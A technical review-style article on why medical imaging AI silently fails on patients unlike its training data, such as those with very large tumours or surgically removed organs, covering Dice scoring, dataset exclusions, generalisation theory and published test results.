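# Failures of medical AI on patients unlike its training data, such as those with very large tumours or major surgical resections

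## Outlier patients and how medical AI is trained and scored

Medical imaging AI is software that finds, outlines or names organs and signs of disease on scans such as CT and MRI. Developers build it by collecting scans from past patients, having people label them, and fitting a model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) until its output matches the labels. The model usually does well on new patients who resemble those past patients. On a patient who differs from them, it can give a wrong answer with no warning or sign of low confidence, which engineers call a silent failure.

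Outlier patients are people whose anatomy or disease is far from what a model was trained on. In one hypothetical case, a man has a lung tumour 10 cm across, and his hospital runs the scan through a model trained on lung nodules, small roundish spots that may be early cancers, none wider than 3 cm. If the tumour and nodules are roughly spherical, his tumour has about 37 times the volume of the largest training nodule. The model may miss the tumour or outline only a small part of it. In another hypothetical case, a surgeon has removed a woman's left kidney, and her scan goes to a model trained only on scans showing two kidneys. The model may draw a left kidney anyway, an error that *HALOS* (Rickmann, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls organ hallucination.

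### Training, testing and the Dice score

Imaging models mostly do one of three jobs. Classification labels an image, for example as benign or malignant. Detection locates something, such as a suspicious spot in the lung. Segmentation marks exactly which points of a scan belong to an organ, a tumour or another structure. In a three-dimensional scan, these points are small blocks of volume called voxels, and *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) treats segmentation as classifying each voxel. Most of the direct evidence on outlier patients comes from segmentation models, so it may not apply to models that name diseases.

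The 2019 Kidney and Kidney Tumor Segmentation Challenge (KiTS19) is a good public example of the usual procedure. *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation* (Heller, Isensee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers gathered CT scans of 300 people who were about to have kidney surgery for suspected cancer at one centre in Minnesota. Students supervised by a clinician traced the kidneys and tumours. The organisers published 210 scans with their outlines as training data. The other 90 scans, from the same source, were the held-out test set, and the organisers kept their outlines private so that no team could train on them. The organisers ranked the predictions of 106 teams from five continents by a single number, the Dice score averaged over kidney and tumour and over all 90 patients.

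The winning entry was a nearly unmodified nnU-Net, a segmentation network that configures itself for each dataset and that researchers now widely use as a baseline. It scored 0.974 for kidneys and 0.851 for tumours. When people outlined 30 of the training scans a second time, the two sets of human outlines scored 0.983 for kidneys and 0.923 for tumours against each other.

A Dice score runs from 0, where the model's outline and the human reference outline share nothing, to 1, where they are identical:

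Dice = 2 × shared voxels ÷ (voxels in the model's outline + voxels in the reference outline)

Suppose the woman's only kidney fills 100,000 voxels, and a model outlines it perfectly but also outlines a nonexistent left kidney of the same size. The model has marked 200,000 voxels, the reference contains 100,000, and the two outlines share 100,000. The score is therefore (2 × 100,000) ÷ (200,000 + 100,000), or 0.67.

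That result is for the KiTS19 scheme, which uses one label for both kidneys. Many other datasets label each kidney separately. The woman's right kidney would then score a perfect 1, but her left would have no reference outline. If the model marks anything as the left kidney, the score is 0, whether it marks a speck or a whole organ. If it correctly marks nothing, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Rickmann and colleagues therefore had to set a rule, scoring 1 when the model correctly marks nothing and 0 when it marks even one voxel. Evaluators who skip organs without a reference outline would not count a falsely marked left kidney.

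Averaging scores across patients hides most of the remaining errors. Five of the 300 KiTS19 patients had a solitary kidney, which would put one or two of them in a random test set of 90. Suppose there are two, and the model marks a second kidney that isn't there in both, scoring 0.67 on each of them and 0.97 on each of the other 88 patients. Its average would be 0.963 instead of 0.970, and few people would investigate a gap that small. Stratified evaluation, or reporting results separately for each kind of patient, would expose the error, but two patients are too few to show how often it happens.

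### Unfamiliar scanners, unfamiliar bodies

A model's training distribution is the range and frequency of the patients, scans and labels it learned from. Hong and colleagues write it as a joint probability P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if similar inputs never or almost never occur in the training distribution. The boundary is not sharp. If five of 300 training patients had a solitary kidney, a sixth such patient could arguably be classed as in-distribution or OOD. A held-out test set from the same source is almost guaranteed to follow the training distribution, so a hospital can use the model's average score on it to estimate performance on more patients of the same sort. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) observe in *OpenMIBOOD* that developers still build and evaluate most AI systems on the assumption that future data will match the training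 data.

A scan can differ from a model's training data because of how it was taken or because of the patient's anatomy. Scanner shift comes from differences in imaging, such as another manufacturer, another contrast setting or a thicker slice. Anatomical shift is a difference in the patient that any scanner would record. Rickmann and colleagues note that research on robustness has dealt mainly with differences in image intensity from scanners and protocols, and much less with differences in anatomy. One likely reason is that scanner differences are easier to imitate. A developer can alter the brightness and contrast of existing scans, but removing a kidney from a scan and making everything around it look as it would after surgery is far more work.

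Testing a model at a second hospital is the usual remedy for an inflated score, but it mostly addresses differences in scanners. The 2021 kidney challenge, described in *The KiTS21 Challenge* (Heller, Isensee and colleagues, 2023), used the 300 Minnesota scans for training and 100 scans from the Cleveland Clinic for testing, because a model can look better on its home hospital's patients than on anyone else's. The test patients were, if anything, less extreme, with a median tumour size of 3.8 cm, against 4.2 cm in the training set. Five training patients and no test patients had stage pT2b tumours, which are wider than 10 cm and still confined to the kidney. This is an incomplete count of large tumours, because one that has grown beyond the kidney is given a higher stage whatever its size, and 26 test patients were at stage pT3a. Even so, a good average on this test set would be little evidence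 of how well a model handles a 10 cm tumour.

OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts one type of brain MRI scan into healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. They treat the same type of scan from a scanner held out of training as a mild change, still inside the distribution. Brain scans of people with strokes or large gliomas (a kind of brain tumour) are near-OOD, because the organ is right but the model has no category for the disease. Scans of the heart or the abdomen are far-OOD. *Devil is in the Queries* (Yuan, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to cancer, where the near-OOD cases are tumour types, usually rare ones, that are missing from the training labels but grow in a familiar organ.

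Far cases are easier to handle. They tend to arise when somebody sends the wrong file, and Hong and colleagues recommend rejecting them outright because any prediction would be meaningless. Near cases are harder because they are legitimate inputs. The file shows the right organ, the patient needs an answer, and the model's output may look plausible even if it is wrong.

The two patients from the beginning fit awkwardly into the existing schemes. Hong and colleagues distinguish contextual shift (the wrong body part or type of scan), semantic shift (a new class of target, such as an unlisted disease) and covariate shift (changes in viewing angle, image quality, scanning protocol and patient group). The man's tumour is still lung cancer, and the woman's missing kidney adds no new class of target either. Both patients would therefore fall under covariate shift, alongside blurred and overexposed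 pictures, even though a sharper picture would help neither of them. Anatomical shift is the more useful term for such patients because their anatomy is what has changed.

A model can still be right about a patient with unusual anatomy. *Automated surgical planning with nnU-Net* (2025) describes a model that outlines the liver's anatomy on MRI. The model had difficulty outlining tumours in patients with earlier local treatment of the liver or an extremely high tumour burden. But it correctly identified the gallbladder as absent in two patients, one with extensive tumours and one who had lost the left half of the liver.

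### Why datasets leave these patients out

Researchers often deliberately exclude unusual patients, for reasons that make sense within the study. The KiTS19 organisers excluded 27 of 329 candidates because the tumour had formed a thrombus, a plug of tumour growing along a vein, and it was unclear where the outline should stop. More recently, *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Renal Lesion Stratification in CT* (2026) excluded patients from the researchers' own hospital who had ambiguous tissue findings or several types of solid tumour. It also excluded lesions under 1 cm, both from the hospital's data and from the external test set. Such exclusions don't affect a model's score, because the missing cases are in neither the training data nor the test data.

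Another reason for the gap in lung models is that many of their scans come from screening trials, which look for early cancer in people who seem well. According to the National Cancer Institute's summary of the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of heavy smokers, grounds for exclusion included a history of lung cancer, the removal of any portion of the lungs, and metal implants in the chest or back. *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Subsolid Pulmonary Nodules* reports that the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial excluded people with a current or previous cancer and anyone who weighed 140 kg or more. These rules are sensible for a screening trial, but they mean that a model trained on the resulting scans has almost no examples of lungs after surgery to learn from.

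Tumour size is limited in a similar way. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans, the nodules range from 3 mm to 30 mm, according to *Computer-aided detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) system for lung cancer*. Radiologists call anything larger a mass, so a dataset of nodules excludes big tumours by definition. *Benign‐malignant classification of pulmonary nodules by low‐dose spiral computerized tomography* explicitly excluded masses over 3 cm, as well as patients with more than ten nodules or an earlier lung cancer. LIDC-IDRI is old but still used. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* relies on it and gives an access date of July 2026.

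Labelling scans also takes a lot of expert time. Four experienced radiologists read the LIDC-IDRI scans in two rounds, first alone and then with one another's marks visible. Tracing organs voxel by voxel is slow too, which keeps segmentation datasets small, and Rickmann and colleagues think this is probably why public ones so rarely include anyone who has had an organ removed. Their own fully outlined set had 63 scans, 18 of them from people without a gallbladder, a far higher share than would be expected by chance.

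### Why hospitals meet them all the same

The UK Biobank, a large British population study that includes body scans, shows how far above chance this is. Rickmann and colleagues requested 19,000 of its scans and counted 701, or 3.7%, from people whose gallbladder had been removed. At that rate, a random draw of 63 scans would contain two or three. A hospital that scans 10,000 abdomens a year would see about 370 such cases if its patients were like the Biobank's volunteers. Gallbladder removal is among the most common abdominal operations, so the figure does not apply to other organs, but it comes from a general population rather than from people who were in hospital because something was wrong.

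Tumours larger than those in a model's training data can be common in a cancer clinic. In *Evaluation of an AI-Powered Lung Nodule Algorithm for Detection and 3D Segmentation*, Weikert, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2019) took a model trained on nodules up to 3 cm and tested it on 320 patients with confirmed lung cancer at a Basel hospital. The mean tumour was 5.0 cm across, and 131 patients (41%) were in the two most advanced categories for tumour size and local spread.

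Together, uncommon tumour types can also make up a sizeable share of patients. Yuan and colleagues collected scans from consecutive patients and set aside all but the most common tumour types as outliers. This removed 71 of 661 patients with pancreatic disease (11%) and 100 of 427 with liver disease (23%). All the scans were taken before treatment, so patients scanned after an operation would add to these numbers.

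Treatment produces outlier patients. The KiTS19 scans show 300 patients shortly before surgery, when only five had a solitary kidney. Surgeons then removed an entire kidney from 112 of the 300.

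## Theory: why a model can be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar patient

Engineers call the process of fitting a model to its training scans empirical risk minimisation. For N training scans x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, the procedure looks for the settings θ that minimise

(1/N) × [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f_θ(x_N), y_N)]

where f_θ(x) is the model's output for scan x, and ℓ, the loss, is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label.

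Every term in this sum comes from a training scan. Suppose that none of those scans resembles the scan of the woman whose left kidney was removed. Two models that give the same output on all N training scans then have the same total, even if one leaves the space empty on her scan and the other draws a kidney there. Minimising the sum therefore does not favour either model.

A few similar patients in the training set may not be enough either. The five KiTS19 patients with a solitary kidney would supply 5 of the 300 terms in the training loss. Suppose a change to the model lowered the loss by 0.5 on each of those five but raised it by 0.01 on each of the other 295. The total loss would fall by 2.5 and rise by 2.95, a net increase of 0.45, so training would not make the change.

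Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) demonstrate this gap formally in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. They construct a network and prove that reaching the lowest possible loss on a finite dataset puts no limit on its output elsewhere. In practice, the network's design, starting values and training steps determine that output. When they fitted small networks to points from a line, a parabola and a sine wave, ordinary networks typically continued their trend at the edge of the data. Networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network, soon levelled off. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that this step keeps the average output within a limit. An output within that limit can still be wrong. For example, a model that estimates tumour size might level off near 3 cm on the man's 10 cm tumour.

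### What a good test score guarantees

A held-out test from the same source has the same gap as the training data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a score on one population can guarantee about another. For models that sort inputs into two classes, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the model's error rate on the population it learned from, which a held-out test estimates. The target error is its error rate on the new population, for example all patients with one kidney. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint model, which is the single model in the available family with the lowest combined error on the two populations.

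The divergence measures how much two models' rate of disagreement can differ between source and target patients. It is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models in the family, so half of it lies between 0 and 1.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On target patients, a model's error is at most the best joint model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source patients plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source patients is at most the sum of their errors there.

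For outlier patients, the divergence is probably a bigger obstacle than λ. Radiologists can read scans of patients with one kidney just as well as scans of patients with two, so a rule that works on both exists, although a given network may be unable to represent it. But if the family includes two models that agree on every ordinary patient and disagree on every patient with one kidney, half the divergence is 1. The upper bound on the error rate is then at least 100%, which any model satisfies.

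Estimating the divergence from scans adds another term, 4 × √[(2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]. Here m is the number of unlabelled scans from each population, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. Even in the simplest useful case, d = 1, with δ = 5%, a hospital would need about 260 scans of one kind of outlier to bring this term alone below 1, and neural networks have far larger values of d.

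*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) calls the bound loose. A loose bound means that a good source score doesn't guarantee success, but it isn't evidence that a model will fail. The bound also concerns average error rates, which can hide errors on a few outliers, just as average Dice scores do.

### Underspecification

Developers produce models that agree on familiar cases but disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

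The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The early counts determine only that difference. For example, a β of 0.5 with a D of 5 and a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 both give 0.3, so they fit the early data equally well but forecast different epidemics later. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

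The researchers then tested ten networks that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and differed only in the random starting values of their last stage of training. Their scores varied little on a standard test set of 3,712 images, but varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) on the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

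This is measured evidence of underspecification in medical imaging, but it comes from a change in camera rather than in patient anatomy. It is reasonable to infer that a change in anatomy would have the same effect. If so, a hospital that has checked one version of a model on patients who have had surgery would have to check again when the developer retrains it, even if the data and the average score stay the same.

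D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong rule. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the training labels, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. Retraining with different starting values cannot fix this problem.

### Confidence far from the training data

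A wrong answer would do less harm if low confidence came with it. A classifier's last step turns a raw score, the logit, into a confidence between 0 and 1. With two classes, the formula is

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

A model that judges whether a lung lesion is malignant from its diameter x in centimetres might learn the logit 4(x − 1) from training on lesions up to 3 cm. Its confidence in malignancy is then 0.5 at 1 cm and 0.9997 at 3 cm, where the logit is 8. At 10 cm, the logit is 36 and the confidence is within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. The model would be just as confident that a harmless 10 cm cyst was malignant, although its training included no lesions wider than 3 cm.

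*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens in a very common class of networks. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network built from such units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input, like the one above. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logits change at constant rates and one class's logit exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the network's confidence in that class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region, a condition the researchers consider very weak.

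They also point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Anatomical shift is a further difficulty, because multiplying a scan's values makes it brighter but doesn't make the tumour bigger. Karimi and Gholipour (2020), in *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, map CT values from −1000 to 1000 onto a scale from 0 to 1, and a scan with a 10 cm tumour would fit on that scale as well as any other. The diameter example applies to scans only if some quantity inside the network grows with tumour size, which is plausible but is a conjecture.

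Other evidence suggests that confidence does not generally rise with distance from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs tended to drift towards one constant answer, close to the best answer a model could give if it ignored its input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, which leaves the network's built-in constants to determine the output. If 30% of the training lesions were malignant, a classifier would drift towards a 30% chance of malignancy, which is suitably cautious. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to fool a model), and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs. An outlier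 patient's scan may also be too close to the training data for the output to have drifted far.

The same drift could be dangerous in segmentation. Suppose one in a thousand training voxels is tumour. For a model trained with cross-entropy, a loss that scores the probability assigned to each voxel's correct label, the best constant answer is a 99.9% chance of healthy tissue at every voxel. A model that drifted towards that answer on the man's scan would miss his tumour with high confidence. This too is a conjecture, because Kang and colleagues tested classification and regression (predicting a number) but not segmentation.

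Karimi and Gholipour found that their segmentation network, trained to outline livers on CT, confidently outlined parts of brain scans. A brain scan is far-OOD for such a network, and whether confidence scores can warn about near-OOD cases has to be tested separately.

### Four mechanisms in medical images

Medical images have regularities that everyday photographs lack. Rickmann and colleagues note that abdominal scans usually show the same organs in the same order, which helps networks learn. But this regularity also lets a network identify organs by position instead of appearance. If every training scan shows a left kidney, a model can do well by marking tissue that looks like kidney, or by marking whatever soft tissue lies beside the spine below the spleen. On the woman's scan, a model using the second rule could label a loop of bowel as a kidney. Real networks probably mix the two rules.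 When Rickmann and colleagues showed a model its few training patients without a gallbladder more often, its performance improved only slightly. This fits the idea that models rely on position but does not prove it, since the model might have had too few such patients to learn from.

A second mechanism comes from limited computer memory, which leads many networks to process a scan in blocks. Karimi and Gholipour used blocks measuring 96 voxels along each side, or 5.8 cm if each voxel were 0.6 mm wide. A block centred on a 3 cm nodule would include at least 1.4 cm of surrounding tissue on every side. A block centred in a spherical 10 cm tumour would fit entirely inside the mass, so it would contain neither the tumour's edge nor any lung. The network would have to recognise the tumour from its texture alone, and it might mistake the block for part of the heart or the chest wall.

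The size of a model's view can be calculated exactly, but it is only conjecture that a view too small for the tumour causes errors. Any such error would also depend on the settings, because larger voxels widen the view but lose fine detail. For brain tumours, Tilborghs, Bertels and colleagues (2022), in *The Dice loss in the context of missing or empty labels*, used 2 mm voxels and output blocks of 80 × 80 × 48 voxels. Each block covers 16 × 16 × 9.6 cm, enough for almost all of a 10 cm mass.

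Labels can also train a model to ignore large tumours. Suppose annotators mark nodules up to 3 cm and leave larger masses unmarked because the dataset is about nodules. If scans with larger masses stay in the training set, the loss treats every voxel of those masses as background and penalises the model for correctly marking one. Adding more scans labelled by the same rule would reinforce the error, so this is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. If the developers instead remove all scans with larger masses, the model gets no training signal about them and might still get them right. The penalty for marking an unlabelled mass follows directly from the definition of the loss, but how often it explains a missed tumour in practice is conjecture.

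Finally, an early processing step can remove the tumour before the detector runs. Some systems first outline the lungs and then search only inside the outline. Healthy lung is mostly air and looks dark on CT, whereas a large tumour is about as bright as the chest wall. If the tumour touches the wall, the outlining step may treat it as part of the wall and leave it out. Suppose, as an illustration, that this happens to 40% of large tumours and the detector finds 95% of the rest. The system then finds 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, of large tumours. Even a perfect detector would raise this only to 60%. The excluded tumours would not produce a low confidence score, because the detector would never receive them. For any particular product, this mechanism remains a conjecture until someone inspects its lung outlines.

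### How the Dice loss treats an absent organ

Suppose, however, that the training set does include patients without a left kidney. A model can still fail to learn from them because of a detail in the loss. Many segmentation models train on a version of the Dice score that accepts partial answers. If p is the model's score between 0 and 1 for a voxel, and y is 1 where the reference marks the organ and 0 elsewhere, then

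Dice loss = 1 − (2 × sum of p × y + ε) ÷ (sum of p + sum of y + ε)

The small number ε, often about 0.0000001, prevents division by zero. Some programs add it only to the denominator (below the division sign), while others add it in both places. When the organ is absent, every y is 0. Writing S for the sum of p, which is roughly the number of voxels the model marks, the loss becomes:

- with ε in the denominator only: 1 − 0 ÷ (S + ε) = 1
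- with ε in both places: 1 − ε ÷ (S + ε) = S ÷ (S + ε)

In the first version, the loss is 1 whether the model draws a whole kidney or nothing, so the model learns nothing from these patients about absence. In the second version, a correct empty answer has a loss of 0, which is why Rickmann and colleagues put ε in both places.

| Voxels marked (S) | ε in denominator only | ε in both places, ε = 0.0000001 | ε in both places, ε = 100,000 |
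|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows why a tiny ε in both places may still not help. Training changes a model by following the slope of the loss, and here the loss stays almost flat until the model marks practically nothing. The slope with respect to any one voxel's score is ε ÷ (S + ε)², which is about 10⁻¹⁷ for a false kidney of 100,000 voxels and the tiny ε. If the patient does have a kidney of 100,000 voxels, and the model marks 100,000 voxels but only half of them correctly, the slope for a wrongly marked voxel is 0.0000025, or 250 billion times as large.

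Tilborghs and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to set ε to about the organ's average volume, as in the last column, and the other is to calculate a single Dice loss over several patients. As long as one of those patients has the organ, false marks in another enlarge the denominator and raise the loss.

To test this, they took 285 brain scans with tumours and blanked the labels of the 75 lower-grade ones. A network that learned from the blank labels should leave such tumours unmarked. With a tiny ε and a separate loss for each patient, the network outlined the lower-grade tumours anyway, with a Dice score of 0.88 against the true outlines. Pooling the loss over two or more patients lowered that score to between 0.20 and 0.24, which means the network had largely learned to leave these tumours unmarked. Its score on the higher-grade tumours also dropped, from 0.89 to 0.83. The tumours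 were still visible in these scans, so the test only imitates an absent organ. When Rickmann and colleagues tried the pooled loss on people without a gallbladder, it did not reduce false outlines.

A model can also learn to leave out structures that are present. Wong, Sinkovskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Multiview and Multiclass Image Segmentation using Deep Learning in Fetal Echocardiography*, trained a network to outline 14 structures in ultrasound images of fetal hearts, using two views that each show only some of the structures. With a tiny ε in both the numerator and denominator of the loss, the scores for some structures suddenly fell to zero even as the training loss improved. The researchers concluded that the network was lowering its loss by leaving those structures out of every image. They removed ε from the numerator so that absent structures no longer affected training.

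This seems to contradict the almost flat slope that Tilborghs and colleagues describe. The difference probably arises because Wong and colleagues took the logarithm of the Dice score before averaging. For the same false kidney, their formula gives a slope of about 0.0000003, which is small but around 30 billion times the slope without the logarithm.

The algebra is proved, and experiments have confirmed that the choice of formula can change what a network learns. But this choice explains only part of organ hallucination. Many models, including Rickmann and colleagues' baseline, combine the Dice loss with cross-entropy, which penalises every falsely marked voxel even when the organ is absent. And if every training patient has the organ, the position of ε makes no difference.

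### Larger and more varied training sets

All these problems may come from small datasets. With enough scans from enough hospitals, the training set would include large tumours, missing kidneys and resection cavities, and patients with them would no longer be outliers. Karimi and Gholipour found some evidence for this when they trained a single network on a mixture of organs and scan types. It was often more accurate and better calibrated than networks trained on one dataset each.

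Experiments with everyday photographs also show large gains from scale. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard network with a larger one first trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. The larger network correctly identified 52% of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 26% for the standard one. But the larger network was still underspecified. Copies of it that differed only in the random choices of their final training stage varied five times as much on the unusual photographs as on ordinary ones.

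The objection holds in medicine only if the training set has enough patients of each relevant kind, including patients with more than one unusual feature. Suppose 2% of patients have a solitary kidney, 4% have no gallbladder, and the two are unrelated. A set of 10,000 scans would contain about 200 patients of the first kind and 400 of the second, but only about eight with both features. The labels would also have to be correct, because training on a million scans with large masses labelled as background would make the problem worse.

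The rare patients would need enough weight in training too. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a model trained on a mixture of source and target data, with a share α of the weight on the target. The gap between the model's weighted error and its target error is at most (1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ). If 2% of the scans come from rare patients and every scan counts equally, α is 0.02, and 98% of the original penalty remains. Giving them more weight would shrink the penalty, but the model would then depend more on a few patients, whose scans may not represent others with the same condition.

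## Tests on patients with large tumours

Some of the 320 Basel patients on whom Weikert and colleagues tested their lung-nodule algorithm were like the hypothetical man with a 10 cm lung tumour. They knowingly used the algorithm, a research tool, on tumours larger than the 3 cm limit in its training data to see whether it could help with staging, in which doctors establish how big a cancer is and how far it has spread.

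The T category is part of staging. A T1 lung tumour is at most 3 cm across, and a T2 tumour is usually between 3 and 5 cm. T3 and T4 tumours are larger or have grown into neighbouring structures such as the chest wall.

| T category | Patients | Mean tumour volume | Tumours found |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 83 | 3.0 ml | 75 (90%) |
| T2 | 106 | 17.8 ml | 75 (71%) |
| T3 | 51 | 56.7 ml | 15 (29%) |
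| T4 | 80 | 210.0 ml | 7 (9%) |

The algorithm missed 148 tumours. Their mean volume was 126 ml, compared with 19 ml for the tumours it found. The scans were low-dose CT with 3 mm slices, taken while the patients breathed freely, whereas developers mostly test nodule software on breath-hold scans. Scan quality is unlikely to explain the decline in detection, however, because the algorithm still found 90% of the T1 tumours under these conditions.

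Few radiologists would overlook a 210 ml tumour, so the greater danger is probably in automatic measurement, for example when a hospital uses software to track tumour volume during treatment. Even when the algorithm found a large tumour, it tended to outline too little of it. Its volumes correlated closely with the manual ones for T1 tumours (r = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), but less closely for T3 tumours (r = 0.52). Even a high correlation doesn't show that the volumes are accurate, because a model that reported exactly half of every tumour's volume would still have an r of 1.

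### Tumour size and contact with the pleura

Detection varied with tumour size and with whether the tumour touched the pleura, the membrane that covers the lungs and lines the chest wall. The algorithm found 94 of the 95 tumours that did not touch the pleura and 78 of the 225 that did.

The system has three stages and could have missed large tumours at more than one of them. In the first, a network outlines the lungs and their lobes. In the second, one network proposes suspicious regions, and another examines a small patch around each region and revises its score. The third outlines the nodule by region growing, which starts inside the nodule and adds neighbouring voxels that look similar. If the lung outline left out a tumour on the chest wall, the system would lose it at the first stage, but a network trained only on small nodules could just as well reject it at the second. Weikert and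 colleagues scored only the final output, so their results don't show which stage failed.

The researchers used a regression to separate the effects of pleural contact, diameter, tumour type and location. Other things being equal, the odds of detection were 74 times as high for tumours that did not touch the pleura as for those that did. The confidence interval is wide (9 to 592) because only one tumour clear of the pleura was missed. Larger diameter independently lowered the odds of detection, by about 38% per extra centimetre if the researchers entered diameter in millimetres, as the size of the coefficient suggests.

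The published counts show, independently of the regression, that contact with the pleura cannot account for the whole decline. If all 95 tumours clear of the pleura were T1 or T2, the remaining 94 T1 and T2 tumours touched it, and the algorithm found 56 of them (60%). All 131 T3 and T4 tumours would also have touched it, and the algorithm found only 22 of those (17%). Any other split that fits the counts leaves a gap of at least 42 percentage points between the two groups.

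Size may not explain the rest of it either. Advanced tumours often press against more of the chest wall or grow into it, and they tend to be less regular in shape. Weikert and colleagues found that the algorithm did better on rounder tumours with a finer texture. The best test of size alone would be a set of large tumours surrounded by healthy lung. At most 23 of the 131 advanced tumours were of this kind, and the algorithm missed at most one of them. It might therefore have had little trouble detecting a large tumour in the middle of a lung.

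### Newer lung software

Software has changed a lot since 2019, but few studies have tested current products on large lung masses. Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment of incidental lung nodules*, examined 374 patients from Heidelberg but left out nodules wider than 30 mm so that the cases would suit all three products. The two products tested for detection found 94% and 96% of the nodules. The six nodules that both missed lay against the diaphragm or next to the mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest.

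*Accuracy and reproducibility of tumor size measurement using a deep-learning–based CDSS in resected lung cancer* (2026) covers a wider range of tumours. A product called MONCAD LCT found 162 of 176 lung tumours on scans taken before surgery. Most of the 14 it missed were small and faint, but some were big enough to detect. Several of the 14 touched or involved the chest wall. Surgeons mostly operate on less advanced lung cancers, so this sample probably includes few patients like the T4 group in Basel.

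Tumours at the edge of the lung therefore still cause errors in 2026, though far fewer than in Weikert and colleagues' study. It is not known whether a current product would find a 10 cm mass on the chest wall.

### Underestimated tumours in the brain and liver

A model can also detect a tumour but underestimate its size. Luque, Skogen and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized evaluation of the extent of resection in glioblastoma with automated early post-operative segmentation*, built a network similar to nnU-Net to outline what remained of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, within 72 hours of surgery. They trained it on 122 labelled scans from their own hospital in Oslo, along with unlabelled ones, and tested it on 248 patients from another Norwegian institution.

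The error grew with the average amount of tumour. On the 122 labelled scans, each outlined by networks that had not trained on its label, the model's mean volume was 1.79 ml and the reference mean was 1.77 ml. On 17 more scans from the same hospital, the model's mean was 16% below the reference mean of 3.10 ml. On the external scans, it was 40% below the reference mean of 4.40 ml.

Luque and colleagues noticed that the shortfall was worst for large tumours. They attribute it to the smaller volumes in the training set, which is plausible, but they add that the two institutions may also have drawn their outlines differently. If the external annotators drew larger outlines, part of the shortfall would be a disagreement over labels. An earlier study that Luque and colleagues cite found that experts do disagree about these scans, with an overlap between annotators equivalent to a Dice score of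 only 0.48. The external hospital also used stronger MRI scanners more often.

The average Dice score did not reveal the problem. Among patients with some tumour left, it was 0.51 on the training hospital's scans and 0.52 on the external ones, so the model appeared to work equally well on both.

The underestimates had little effect on the model's main task, deciding whether more than 1 ml of tumour remained. On the external scans, it identified 87% of the patients above that limit, and 90% of those it placed above the limit were above it. Every patient it misclassified had less than 4 ml of tumour. A 10 ml remnant measured as 6 ml is still over the limit, but the same error could mislead a doctor using the volume to judge how fast the tumour was growing.

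*A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors and Lymph Nodes* (2026) reports tests of nnU-Net models on five patients with liver tumours. One patient had a 719 ml tumour, nine times the volume of the largest in the training data (80.4 ml). The pre-trained model scored a Dice of 0.27 on this patient and at least 0.83 on each of the others. Fine-tuning (further training on new scans) raised the 0.27 only to 0.40. At that score, the model found a quarter of the tumour if everything it marked was tumour. The researchers consider the tumour's size a likely reason for the low scores, though results from one patient are not enough to rule out other causes.

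### Large tumours that models outline well

Other studies have found the opposite pattern. In *Radiologic versus Segmentation Measurements to Quantify Wilms Tumor Volume on MRI in Pediatric Patients* (2023), Buser, van der Steeg and colleagues trained nnU-Net on MRI scans of 45 children with Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. The median Dice score was 0.75 for tumours below 300 ml, 0.90 between 300 and 500 ml, and 0.92 above 500 ml. A sphere 10 cm across has a volume of 524 ml, so the network did best on tumours about as big as the hypothetical man's.

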